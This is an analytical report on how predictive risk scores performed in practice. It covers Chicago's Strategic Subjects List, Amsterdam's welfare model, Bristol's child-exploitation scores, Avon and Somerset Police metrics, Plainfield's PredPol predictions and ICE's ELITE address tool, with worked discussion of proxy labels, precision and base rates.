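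RAND measured crime using police records, as in Los Angeles. The programme's design also listed more "quality arrests" (roughly, arrests of people with serious records) as a final outcome alongside less crime, although officers can raise the number of such arrests by stopping more people.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the first version of its Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people and was meant to help reduce gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports RAND's evaluation of the pilot, which used police data, interviews in all 22 districts and observation of management meetings.

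The model's target label was whether a person would become a homicide victim. It had only two inputs, both from arrest records. One counted the person's co-arrestees who were later killed. The other counted killings among people who had been arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees. Recent links carried more weight.

These were data the police already held, and they left most future victims out of reach. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out:

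| Victim's position in the police data | Homicide victims | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 1% |
| Not on the list, but linked to an earlier victim | 64 | 16% |
| Arrest record, but no such link | 253 | 62% |
| No criminal record | 85 | 21% |

Even a list of everyone with a link would have included only 67 of the 405 victims. The model had no way to distinguish the other 338 from hundreds of thousands of other people.

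Headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In seven districts, commanders assigned officers to seek out the listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people if they happened to notice them, and the other five districts did some of both. More than two thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at management meetings did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. One district sent a commander and someone from a charity to warn people of their risk and tell them about services, but the researchers could not track whether anyone received those services.

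The police would not assign names to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores. There were many such people because headquarters staff had adjusted the model's list using their own intelligence, and because some districts had few high-scoring residents. The researchers weighted the unlisted people to resemble the listed ones in age, arrests, earlier victimisation and other recorded traits, then adjusted for the remaining differences. Staff may still have chosen people who were more dangerous in ways the data did not record.

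Over the following year, the 426 listed people had more contact with police than the comparison group. They were not significantly more or less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is based on only nine arrests among the listed people.

Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues found this explanation more plausible than the idea that the list had provoked shootings, and thought the list might have helped police solve cases. But because being on the list made a person more likely to be a suspect, an arrest can't confirm a prediction. Police had nevertheless defended the list's accuracy partly by citing the share of arrested people who were on it, according to mathbabe's blog post *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect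 people or deter crime* (2016).

### Which explanations the Chicago data can exclude

The pilot could have failed to reduce violence because the model predicted the wrong outcome, because it predicted badly, or because police had no effective way to act on its predictions.

Unreported crime, the usual fault of crime data, had little effect on the label because police learn of nearly every homicide. But the label fit poorly with how police used the list, because the model did not distinguish likely victims, who may need protection, from likely gunmen, who may need watching. Of the 426 people, 29 were shot or arrested for a shooting in the following year. Only nine were arrested, so at least 20 were shot but not arrested for a shooting. This suggests that the list identified victims more often than suspects, but many shootings never lead to an arrest, and some of those victims may also have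 shot someone. The data therefore can't rule out that the model predicted the wrong outcome, or show how much harm that did.

Poor prediction is enough to explain why the list did not lower the city's homicide rate. If police had saved all three listed people who were killed, the city would still have had 402 homicides. Monthly homicides did fall by about four after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested dates several months before its release, so the decline had already begun.

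The score identified people at high risk. About 0.7% of listed people were killed within a year, compared with 0.003% of residents without a criminal record. But the rate was 0.4% among unlisted people with a link to an earlier victim, and because only three listed people were killed, the difference between 0.7% and 0.4% could be due to chance. There is little evidence that the ranking predicted deaths much better than a link alone.

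The lack of a plan is the best-supported explanation for why listed people were no safer than similar people off the list. Low recall doesn't explain this result. The interviews show that most officers did little beyond making contact, and Saunders and colleagues questioned whether this counted as a prevention strategy. Police didn't simply ignore the list, since the records show that contact increased.

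The study still can't rule out that being listed had an effect. The estimated chance of being shot was about 20% lower for listed people, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 63% lower to 75% higher. The study also can't show whether a better plan would have worked. To find out, Chicago would have had to offer a specific form of help to a random half of the people with similar scores, then count how many in each half were shot, using hospital records as well as police files.

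The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the model, later improved it. Saunders and colleagues report the institute's claim that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large gain in precision. But if the figure includes people arrested for shootings, it partly reflects how police used the list.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

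Amsterdam dropped a risk score because of a pilot, before fully adopting it. The city wanted to prevent welfare fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and built a model called Smart Check to select benefit applications for closer examination. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical records which details were associated with applications that had "required further investigation". An employee then checked the applications it flagged.

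That label records a need for investigation, not fraud, and how often a group receives it depends on how readily earlier staff investigated that group.

Amsterdam took more care than some other authorities. It tested its welfare fraud model for bias, found some and revised the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by journalists who had investigated similar systems in five European countries, says that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. A secondary account, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, says that Amsterdam's model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the corrections included reweighting, which makes some past cases count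 for more when the model is trained.

The city then tried the revised model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the journalists' investigation. MIT Technology Review (2025), which took part in the investigation, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

This kind of correction can balance a model's errors only as measured against the old labels. New applicants may differ from past ones, and new checks may find things that earlier staff did not look for. A live pilot can reveal both problems. But if staff check only the applications the model flags, the pilot has selective labels, and the city would need random checks like the US tax authority's to learn how much the model misses.

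The city had written in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. After seeing the results, it scrapped the model.

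## Case reports from police forces: a child-protection model rebuilt on the data that remained

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot, but police and social workers in Bristol, in south-west England, had risk scores for exploited children for several years before the council gave them up. Nobody ran a trial there, so the evidence consists of documents, staff interviews and performance records. Wilding and Burgess obtained much of it through public records requests for their 2026 investigation *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, written for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED.

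### A label that did not depend on recorded crime

In 2016, a review of a large abuse case in Bristol criticised local agencies for reacting to child sexual exploitation instead of preventing it. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police already had a joint data team, Insight Bristol, which combined police, school, housing, benefit and social care records in the Think Family Database. The team decided to use these records to find exploited children whom the agencies had overlooked.

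Insight Bristol (2019) explains in an application for a policing award that a target label based on recorded crimes would have missed many victims, because many don't see themselves as victims and complaints often reach the police years later. The team instead based the label on children whom the charity Barnardo's had accepted into its sexual exploitation service after a specialist assessment. Wilding and Burgess report that the charity supplied anonymised data on 1,000 abused children. The team used the children's records as they stood on the day Barnardo's began helping them, because that help reduces the risk and would have obscured the pattern. The model then scored other children by how closely they resembled this group on more than 90 indicators, such as going missing, exclusion from school, homelessness and domestic abuse.

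A child still had to come to a professional's attention to count as a case, but nobody had to report a crime, so case status is a better label than an arrest for a hidden offence.

Each child also had a simpler score, which Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes as a total of known risk factors in police data. The final score was the higher of the two.

The model flagged 94% of the children in the Barnardo's group, and they made up 69% of all the children it flagged. For every 1,000 children in the group, it flagged 940 of them and about 420 children outside the group. The team tested the model on the same children it had learned from, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The team also counted the flagged children outside the group as children whose risk had gone unnoticed.

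Two years later the council reported a precision of about 80%, with some 450 children flagged. Hurfurt (2021), of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, drew the opposite conclusion from the other 20% in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, warning that the model might have wrongly flagged around 90 children. The precision figure supports neither conclusion, because a flagged child outside the known group could be an undiscovered victim or a false alarm. Someone would have had to assess those children to find out. Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2018) interviewed the Bristol team for *Data Scores as Governance* and learned that it had not evaluated how the system affected frontline decisions or whether early intervention worked.

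### The council data disappear

In a 2020 entry on OECD OPSI, a website about innovation in government, the Insight Bristol team said it wanted to expand from the city's 535,000 people to the 1.6 million in the whole police area. That area has five councils, and the police wanted to score children in all five the same way. They tried to reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils, but the talks stalled. The police then stopped using Bristol's council data, which left only their own.

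The model's stated purpose was still to find exploited children, but the remaining records covered crime victims and perpetrators, and lacked most of the social information the model had used before. A girl who had stopped going to school and whose family was about to lose its home might not appear in police records.

In 2023, the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project for Bristol and for neighbouring Somerset, which was planning a similar system. Wilding and Burgess quote the review at length. Council staff told the reviewers that the scores had become inaccurate and that children who should have appeared on the lists were missing. One employee had complained in an email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below people who had committed burglaries. Another said that staff knew of girls who were being criminally exploited but never came up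 "cause they don't fit".

The team had used the higher of its two scores as the final score, which could explain the burglary complaint. For example, one child with a long police record might have 70 points on the police index and 20 from the predictive model, while a second child has 30 on the index and 85 from the model. The second child ranks first, with 85 against 70. Without school and housing data, the model might give her only 25. Her final score would then drop to 30, and the first child would move ahead of her. This explanation is uncertain because the later version may have combined the scores differently.

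Social Finance called the risk models the "weakest element" of the project but found that the database helped staff and could speed up responses. *Insight Bristol*, Bristol City Council's public page about the team, includes the praise for the database but not the criticism of the risk models. According to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026), the council shut down both its sexual exploitation model and its criminal exploitation model in May 2023 because they were "not fit for operational use".

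### Nearly a natural experiment

The Bristol case comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control change one factor and leave the others much as they were. The model's purpose stayed the same, and social workers in the same city saw the scores before and after. The police changed the data for an administrative reason, not because the old scores had failed or the children had changed. If quality dropped as suddenly as staff said, the loss of the council data is the most obvious explanation.

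It is harder to say what kind of failure this was. If the police kept the Barnardo's label, the model still predicted the same outcome from less information, so the problem was weak prediction, not a proxy gap. If they also replaced the label with something from their own files, such as an officer's note that a child might be exploited, the target had changed too. Social Finance wanted to test the models but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept records of the decision to stop using them. A later section covers the rules on keeping these records.

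Data quality is another possible cause. In 2018 the team told Dencik and colleagues that arrest records contained many errors because people give false names and dates of birth. To compensate, it had given more weight to sources it trusted more, such as housing applications and unemployment records, which the police later gave up. The scores could therefore have got worse even if police files had covered the right children.

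The evidence that they got worse is staff testimony, with no count of how many vulnerable children each version found. Gary Davies, the former police chief superintendent who led Insight Bristol, says that most of the children with the highest scores under the original model already had social workers, and that the output mostly told staff what they already knew. Staff would have found such a list accurate because it matched what they knew. A list from police data would contain less familiar names, and some of those children might have been in danger. One employee used to check all 30 names on a list but gave up because it took too long. A written record of those checks would have been better evidence than what survives.

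The burglary complaint is also ambiguous. Insight Bristol notes that exploiters often force their victims to commit thefts, so a child who burgles houses may be a victim too. A single email doesn't show how often the scores came out in that order.

The comment about missing girls concerned the criminal exploitation model, whose data may have changed less. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that this model also drew on rent arrears and free school meals. But the council says the model only added up risk factors from police data, because there was no clearly defined group of criminally exploited children to learn from. The 2020 entry on OECD OPSI falls between these accounts, describing risk factors in police data that the team checked against council data. If the council's description is right, the model would have missed exploited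 girls without police records from the start.

If the code had survived, analysts could have run both versions of the model on the same Barnardo's children and counted how many each one found. Changing the data source can also test other scores, as a later section discusses.

Councillor Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, says analytics never replaced professional judgment. Davies goes further, saying his staff neither understood nor valued the scores, so any effect on children would have been minimal. But the Bristol Cable reports that social workers used the models to decide which children to help first. If Davies is right, the scores had little effect, good or bad, and the staff who judged them had paid them little attention.

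### The force's own performance records

The exploitation models were two of at least 23 that Avon and Somerset Police built. The force gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models from 2017 to 2024, and WIRED passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision. The precision of a model for predicting burglars stayed below 10% for more than three years, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged went on to offend. The figures for several other models shifted sharply. Eticas relied on the force's own calculations and did not test the models.

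The force replied that it never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated audit had kept scoring it from a static file that nobody deleted. If so, three years of low scores may be one poor result that the software kept repeating, and no officer would have acted on the predictions. The force says that it updates or turns off models that have problems, and that it is now looking for an independent party to review them.

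The force does use a model in its Offender Management App, which it designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. In The Bristol Cable (2020), a manager at the force said its modelling relied mainly on crime incidents, demographic data other than ethnicity, and call and dispatch records. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) lists an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9% for the "Offender" model. These figures match Wilding and Burgess's report that the app's model identifies one in three of the people who offend, and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend.

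The force did not publish the base rate, but anyone can work it out from the other figures:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision).

About 1% of people, or roughly 975 in every 100,000, reoffend according to police records. Out of those 100,000, the model flags about 440 people, is right about 330 of them and misses 645 reoffenders. Its 99.2% accuracy is almost no evidence that it works, since a model that flagged nobody would be 99.0% accurate. Its precision is more impressive, at 77 times what random selection would give.

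But at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The force also reports a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71. This measure combines true and false positives and negatives into one score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For a model that beats chance, it can't exceed the square root of precision times recall, which here is √(0.755 × 0.339), or about 0.51.

The results for violence by adults are suspicious for another reason. That model supposedly finds 99.6% of the adults who reoffend violently, with a precision of 98.5%, and nobody can predict violence that well. Figures this high usually mean that information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs, or that the police had already recorded the outcome when they calculated the score.

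Even correct figures would measure success only against police records, because an "offender" in these tests is someone whom police linked to an offence. Avon and Somerset Police states in *Data science* that none of its models assess how likely a person is to commit a crime, and that they provide a risk score to aid professional judgment. Yet the force describes the "Offender" model as giving the "risk of reoffending", and precision is meaningful only if the score predicts some event.

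To check for racial bias, the force compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas said this comparison does not test whether a model discriminates. Two groups can have the same average score even if, at every score, people in one group are less dangerous than people in the other. The hospital study found this kind of error by looking at patients' health.

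### What a low precision can mean

Critics often treat precision below 10% as proof that a model has the wrong objective. The table shows three hypothetical models that each flag 100 people out of 10,000.

| Model | People with the recorded outcome | Flagged people who have it | Precision | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good predictor, rare outcome | 20 | 9 | 9% | 45 times better |
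| Weak predictor, common outcome | 600 | 9 | 9% | 1.5 times better |
| Good predictor, wrong target | 600 | 90 | 90% | 15 times better |

The two models with 9% precision differ greatly in quality, and neither figure measures whether the model has the right target. The model with the wrong target looks best because a performance log compares predictions with the label, not with the goal. So neither the burglary model's low precision nor the Offender Management App's higher precision is evidence about whether the model has a proxy gap.

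Low recording rates also make a model look less precise than it is. If a burglary model flags 100 people, 45 of them commit burglaries, and police identify the burglar in one case out of five, the log will contain nine correct predictions. Precision measured against the label is then 9%, although true precision is 45%.

An agency needs both the log and a second measure of its goal to tell a wrong target from weak prediction. A model that predicts poorly will do badly on both, but one with the wrong target can do well on the log and still flag the wrong people according to the second measure. In Bristol, specialists could have provided that measure by assessing a random sample of flagged and unflagged children without seeing their scores.

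Weak prediction is common enough in child protection that it should be the first explanation to consider. IICSA's *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report*, from the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, cites research on predictive models in four other areas. Those models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of the children they flagged were not at risk. The inquiry also reports that Bristol rated its own model's precision and recall as "Very Strong" in September 2020. The council shut the model down less than three years later.

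### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

A count from Plainfield, New Jersey, shows how much rare events can lower a success rate. The city's police bought PredPol's software, later renamed Geolitica. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the software's predictions for February to December 2018 with the crimes in police reports. It excluded the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the predicted area, since a patrol might have prevented the crime, leaving 23,631.

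A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the predicted shift. The journalists made the boxes slightly larger than the company's own, which favoured the software. Even so, fewer than 100 predictions (under 0.5%) were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

But police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in that period, or about one a day, while the software marked 80 boxes a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect system making that many predictions would have been right only 1.4% of the time. Some predictions overlapped, so the highest possible success rate was a little higher. The low success rate is therefore mostly due to the number of boxes the software marked.

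Recall is more informative here. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, including 20 of 139 robberies and aggravated assaults but only 8 of 116 burglaries. How good that is depends on how much of the city the boxes covered. The Markup judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map and noted that officers already know where crime clusters.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings, and it was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used the software often, "if at all" (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023). The count is therefore unusually free of distortion from patrols, which had little chance to prevent the predicted crimes or discover extra ones.

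The journalists measured success by reported crime, as the Los Angeles trial did, so their count tests how accurate the predictions were, but not whether reported crime was the right thing to predict.

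## Case reports from US immigration enforcement: finding dangerous people and finding people with known addresses

Avon and Somerset Police kept scoring vulnerable children after losing most of their data on them. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation inside the country, has instead gained data, much of it about where people live. Officers search some of it with ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the software company Palantir. According to the user guide, ELITE is meant to prioritise "high-value targets", but the score that reporters have described measures confidence in a person's address.

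Whether that creates a proxy gap depends on ICE's goal, which officials have described in different ways. Tricia McLaughlin of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told Fox News that the president's mandate was to deport "the worst of the worst criminal illegal aliens" (*Federal judge rules against DHS on warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon*). If so, ICE needs to rank people by danger. But Dinan (2026), in The Washington Times, describes a wider policy of arresting anyone officers find who is in the country illegally. Under that policy, a reliable address is nearly all an officer needs, so an address score fits the goal quite well.

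### What an officer sees in ELITE

404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the first detailed report on the tool, drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. Officers see potential deportation targets on a map and can open a dossier on each one. According to IBTimes UK, the dossier contains a photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and last known address, with a score from 0 to 100 for confidence in the address. The addresses come from sources including the federal health department. 404 Media later published a version of the tool's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

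A score of 80 could mean that officers find the person at 80% of such addresses, or only that the address is more reliable than one scored 60. ICE could check which is true by counting how often its officers find the right person at addresses with each score. This would not measure how dangerous those people are, even if the scores proved perfectly accurate.

The address data probably also cover some people better than others. Someone who enrols in a health programme and gives a current address is easy to find, unlike someone who avoids government offices, pays rent in cash and moves every few months. This difference does not depend on whether either person is violent, though someone hiding from the police has an extra reason to live like the second person.

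The map plots people with what officers call an "immigration nexus", a term from testimony in an Oregon court case. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that a nexus could mean little more than earlier contact with immigration authorities, and could apply to people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. A crowded area on the map may therefore contain many people whom ICE has no power to deport. Someone who crossed the border unnoticed and has never dealt with the authorities would have no such nexus, however dangerous they were.

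### Three ways to rank the same people

Suppose a team can make 1,000 visits and has three groups of 1,000 people to choose from. The table gives each person's chance of committing serious violence within two years if left alone, and the chance that the address on file is right. Within each group, dangerous people are as easy to find as everyone else.

| Group | Chance of serious violence | Chance the address is right | People found in 1,000 visits | Dangerous people found |
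|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| B | 8% | 70% | 700 | 56 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 900 | 9 |

The order is A, B, C when ranked by danger and the reverse when ranked by address. Multiplying the two chances puts B first at 5.6%, followed by A at 4% and C at 0.9%.

The product has the same form as the true rate times the recording rate, which distorted the police model's results in the earlier two-group example. Here, though, multiplying can be right, because a visit to an empty flat removes nobody dangerous from the street. A team with a fixed number of visits and a fixed list of addresses finds more dangerous people by starting with group B, so an agency can fairly defend some use of address confidence.

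That defence assumes the addresses can't be improved. If investigators spent a few weeks tracing group A and raised the share of correct addresses above 28%, group A would become the better choice. A dangerous person with a poor address may need more detective work, but a list sorted by the product would move that person down. Sorting by address alone is much harder to defend if the goal is to find dangerous people, because the team would find only 9 among 900.

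A count of arrests gives the opposite impression, since group C produces four and a half times as many as group A. One ICE agent testified in Oregon that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, and Biometric Update notes that White House adviser Stephen Miller has spoken of a national target of 3,000. To make eight arrests, a team would need about nine visits in group C but 40 in group A. Officers under that order would tend to pursue people who are easy to find, even if they never saw an address score.

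### One morning in Woodburn

Much of what is publicly known about how ELITE is used comes from *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a lawsuit over ICE arrests in Oregon. The first plaintiff, whom court papers identify only by initials, was arrested in Woodburn on 30 October 2025. In December, officers testified about that operation.

One officer described ELITE as a map of the United States, "kind of like Google Maps", and said it drew on several sources and gave probabilities, not certainty. According to Biometric Update, the court record indicates that officers used the app to find areas with more people who had some link to the immigration system. The judge highlighted testimony that the leads were generally "not accurate".

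In Woodburn, the team went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. One officer called the site "target rich" in a group message, meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random, and a colleague looked them up. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, the team followed it without confirming who was driving.

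During the arrest, an officer photographed the plaintiff and ran her face through another app, Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", and the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned someone else.

This testimony is good evidence that ELITE can influence where officers go, because the witnesses worked for the agency, spoke under oath and had little reason to exaggerate the tool's faults. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens. The reported testimony doesn't establish that the Portland office's "intelligence" came from ELITE, and the phrase "target rich" referred to parked vehicles. The judge concluded that officers had picked Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there, which local officers would have known without ELITE.

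"Not accurate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people had moved, that the wrong person was attached to an address, or that the person was a citizen. Wrong addresses are prediction errors, which better data would reduce. It is a different problem if the tool gives the correct address of a citizen with no criminal record, because officers would still be sent to someone of no interest to ICE.

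### What the Oregon court decided

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. The ruling concerned warrantless arrests, a narrower question than the dispute about the app. Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, he found that the evidence showed a pattern of warrantless arrests in Oregon in which officers had not assessed whether the person was likely to escape.

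The order requires an assessment before each such arrest, and ICE must send documentation of those arrests to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It does not ban ELITE or rule on whether the tool finds dangerous people. Whether an arrest is lawful under the escape test does not depend on how dangerous the person is.

The opinion does bear on the proxy question because the judge discusses "collaterals", ICE's word for people officers encounter during an operation but were not looking for. Dinan quotes the judge's observation that abuses "spike" when ICE moves from specific individuals to wide sweeps. A map of where many people with an immigration nexus live is well suited to a sweep, whereas officers looking for one named person need only one reliable address.

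ICE denied having a pattern or practice of unlawful warrantless arrests, and its lawyers pointed to a January memo from the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons. According to CBS News' *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*, Lyons told agents in the memo not to arrest anyone without a warrant unless they had probable cause to think the person would escape, but he also widened the grounds they could cite for thinking so. The judge suggested that agents' conduct had not matched the memo. McLaughlin dismissed the case as an attempt by activists and judges to stop deportations, and said that DHS follows the Constitution and federal law.

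One of the people who testified, Victor Cruz Gamez, is a 56-year-old grandfather who had a work permit and a pending visa application. He was arrested after a traffic stop, and ICE held him for three weeks. A government lawyer apologised to him in court. Nothing in the published accounts connects his arrest to ELITE.

### Appeals and a second ruling

The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 6 April 2026. After the judge certified the wider group of plaintiffs in June, the government appealed that decision there too. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the appeals court to dismiss the second appeal because the government had not sought the required permission, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*. Habeas Dockets' list of filings, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, shows that Judge Kasubhai refused on 31 August to suspend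 his decision during the appeals.

On 2 November 2026 the judge ruled that ICE had consistently failed to follow the injunction, which was still under appeal. The government had disclosed 13 warrantless arrests in six months, but he found that the real number was significantly higher, partly because many of the warrants ICE relied on were invalid. Government lawyers denied any violation.

The most important finding for anyone studying ELITE concerned a false arrest form. In July, officers followed a car near Ashland after identifying its driver from a vehicle check. They also arrested the passenger, whom they had not identified. IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Destroys ICE Credibility* reports that an officer's arrest form described the passenger as someone the team had identified beforehand and had a warrant for. The officer said he had copied the account about the driver and failed to correct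 it. The judge found that he had lied.

An analyst working from that form would count the passenger's arrest as planned, although the officers had met him by chance. According to KLCC's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026), the judge wrote that the case called into question every such form that ICE officers in Oregon had completed. He also found nearly identical wording in the reports of many different arrests. Only one lie was proven, and he did not estimate how many forms were false. Still, a study that relied on officers' accounts of why they arrested someone could reach badly wrong conclusions.

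### The department's description of the same tool

DHS describes ELITE much more modestly in its public inventory of AI systems. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the problem is that criminal records and warrants contain addresses in messy, hard-to-read text. A commercial language model extracts each address and puts it into a standard format. Officers then review the leads, decide which are worth pursuing and share them with other offices. The tool has been in use since 7 June 2025.

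The department first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", then determined that it was not. This federal category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. The department reasoned that the AI produces only standardised addresses, and that officers check these addresses and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

This account and the reporting can both be true. The inventory covers the part of ELITE that uses AI, and it mentions neither the map nor the confidence score. Plotting addresses on a map doesn't require AI. The address extraction has no target label, so it can't be criticized for predicting the wrong outcome. The AI may even make the people who are easy to find a closer match for the people who are dangerous. It extracts addresses from criminal records, so it should mostly add addresses for people with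 a criminal record, whereas the health department's data add addresses for people who may never have been arrested.

The department's reasoning is less convincing about the tool as a whole. A decision to send a team to one apartment complex instead of another has no legal effect on any particular person. Officers can later arrest someone there because of a number plate, a photograph or an answer to a question, and they will record that as the basis. ELITE could therefore determine who was at risk of arrest without being the principal basis for any arrest.

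Human review has a similar limit. An officer who confirms that an address is current has verified the lead, but has not checked whether a more dangerous person with no known address should have come first, and that person may never appear on the officer's screen.

### The criminal records of people arrested

If ICE's purpose is to remove dangerous people, one place to look for a proxy gap is the criminal records of those it takes into custody. In November 2025, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that 73% of people booked into ICE custody since the start of October had no criminal conviction and 5% had been convicted of a violent crime.

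In these figures, "no conviction" includes people with pending criminal charges, so an agency that adds charges to convictions will report a higher "criminal" share of the same people. A conviction can be for a traffic offence. The count covers only people booked into detention, so it leaves out anyone arrested and released without booking. Convictions also leave out unreported violence and perhaps crimes committed abroad.

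Even so, 5% is low for an agency pursuing the worst offenders. We can't attribute it to ELITE, because at least three other changes would produce a similar mix. Arrest targets reward teams for finding people quickly. A policy of arresting collaterals adds people whom no one selected for their criminal record. Officers have also made many arrests on streets and in homes, where they meet people without convictions more often than in jails.

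Where arrests take place can by itself greatly change the share of arrested people who have a conviction. ICE data cited in court show 574 arrests in Oregon between 5 February and 31 July 2026, of which 504, or 88%, took place in the community rather than in custody. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people arrested in jails have a conviction, compared with 30% of people arrested elsewhere. If 30% of arrests happen in the community, 65% of the people arrested will have a conviction. If the community share rises to 88%, only 36% will, even though officers choose people in each setting exactly as before.

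### Records that would separate the explanations

ICE could test these explanations with records it probably holds already. Each one predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Officers choose people by address score | Among people with similar criminal records, officers try to visit those with higher scores more often |
| Officers are trying to meet arrest targets | The share with convictions falls when targets rise, including in teams that don't use ELITE |
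| Officers arrest more collaterals | The fall is mostly among people for whom ICE had no lead beforehand |
| More arrests take place outside jails | The overall share falls, but stays about the same within each setting |

The first test needs data on attempted visits as well as arrests. Suppose officers ignore the address score and visit 100 people with good addresses and 100 with bad ones. They might arrest 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Arrests would still rise steeply with the score, so a table of arrests by score can't show whether officers chose people by address or just found those with good addresses more easily.

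Comparing arrests before and after 7 June 2025 would also mislead. Miller announced the target of 3,000 arrests a day in late May, shortly before the tool arrived, so the comparison could not separate their effects. If ICE offices began using ELITE at different times, analysts could compare early and late adopters in the same month, when both were under the same national target. They would need the date each office gained access and some measure of how much its officers used the app. IBTimes UK dates the start of Palantir's $29.9 million contract for the tool to September 2025, so most officers may not have started using it in June.

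If ICE keeps usage logs, they would help more than arrest forms, because the software would record which areas and dossiers officers opened, and when, without relying on an officer's later account. Analysts could link the logs to the criminal histories of everyone the team might have visited, including the people it passed over. Without data on the people passed over, nobody can tell whether officers skipped dangerous people or had none to choose from.

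The Oregon case may produce some of this. In September the judge allowed the plaintiffs to question ICE about how it conducted operations in the state in October and November 2025, and allowed questions about missing data from one agent. In November he ordered ICE to give the plaintiffs' lawyers documents on civil immigration arrests across Oregon, and body-camera footage of those made from 1 September 2026 onwards. The footage could show whether officers knew whom they were arresting, but not why they had driven to that street.

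### Drivers flagged by their movements

ICE officers also find people through their vehicles. An officer testified in September that agents had used number-plate readers to identify the people detained in two of the Oregon arrests. The Border Patrol, another DHS agency, has programmes that flag drivers from number-plate and financial records, according to reports by the Associated Press in November 2025 and 404 Media in September 2026.

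In the system the Associated Press described, cameras record passing vehicles, and an algorithm flags drivers whose origin, destination and route seem suspicious. Agents can stop the car themselves or alert local police, who may pull the driver over for something minor such as speeding. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that federal law, the Constitution and a strict internal policy govern its use of the readers.

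The goal here is to catch smugglers and traffickers, but the data describe travel. Some smugglers make quick trips to the border and return by back roads, as do truck drivers, people with relatives on the other side and people who live nearby. An unusual route is easy to record and can be a reasonable clue, but its value depends on how often officers find a crime when they stop someone because of it.

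That yield is a form of precision, so a low figure can still be far better than chance if smuggling is rare. But at a yield of 2%, police would stop 49 other drivers for every smuggler they caught. The number of seizures alone isn't enough to calculate the yield, and seizures rise with the number of stops even if the algorithm is no better than chance.

If police stop a driver because of a flag but record only a speeding offence, nobody can later distinguish that stop from ordinary traffic enforcement. Searches that find nothing are the easiest to lose track of, because they may not lead to a court case. An agency that counted only the tips that led to charges would calculate a yield close to 100%.

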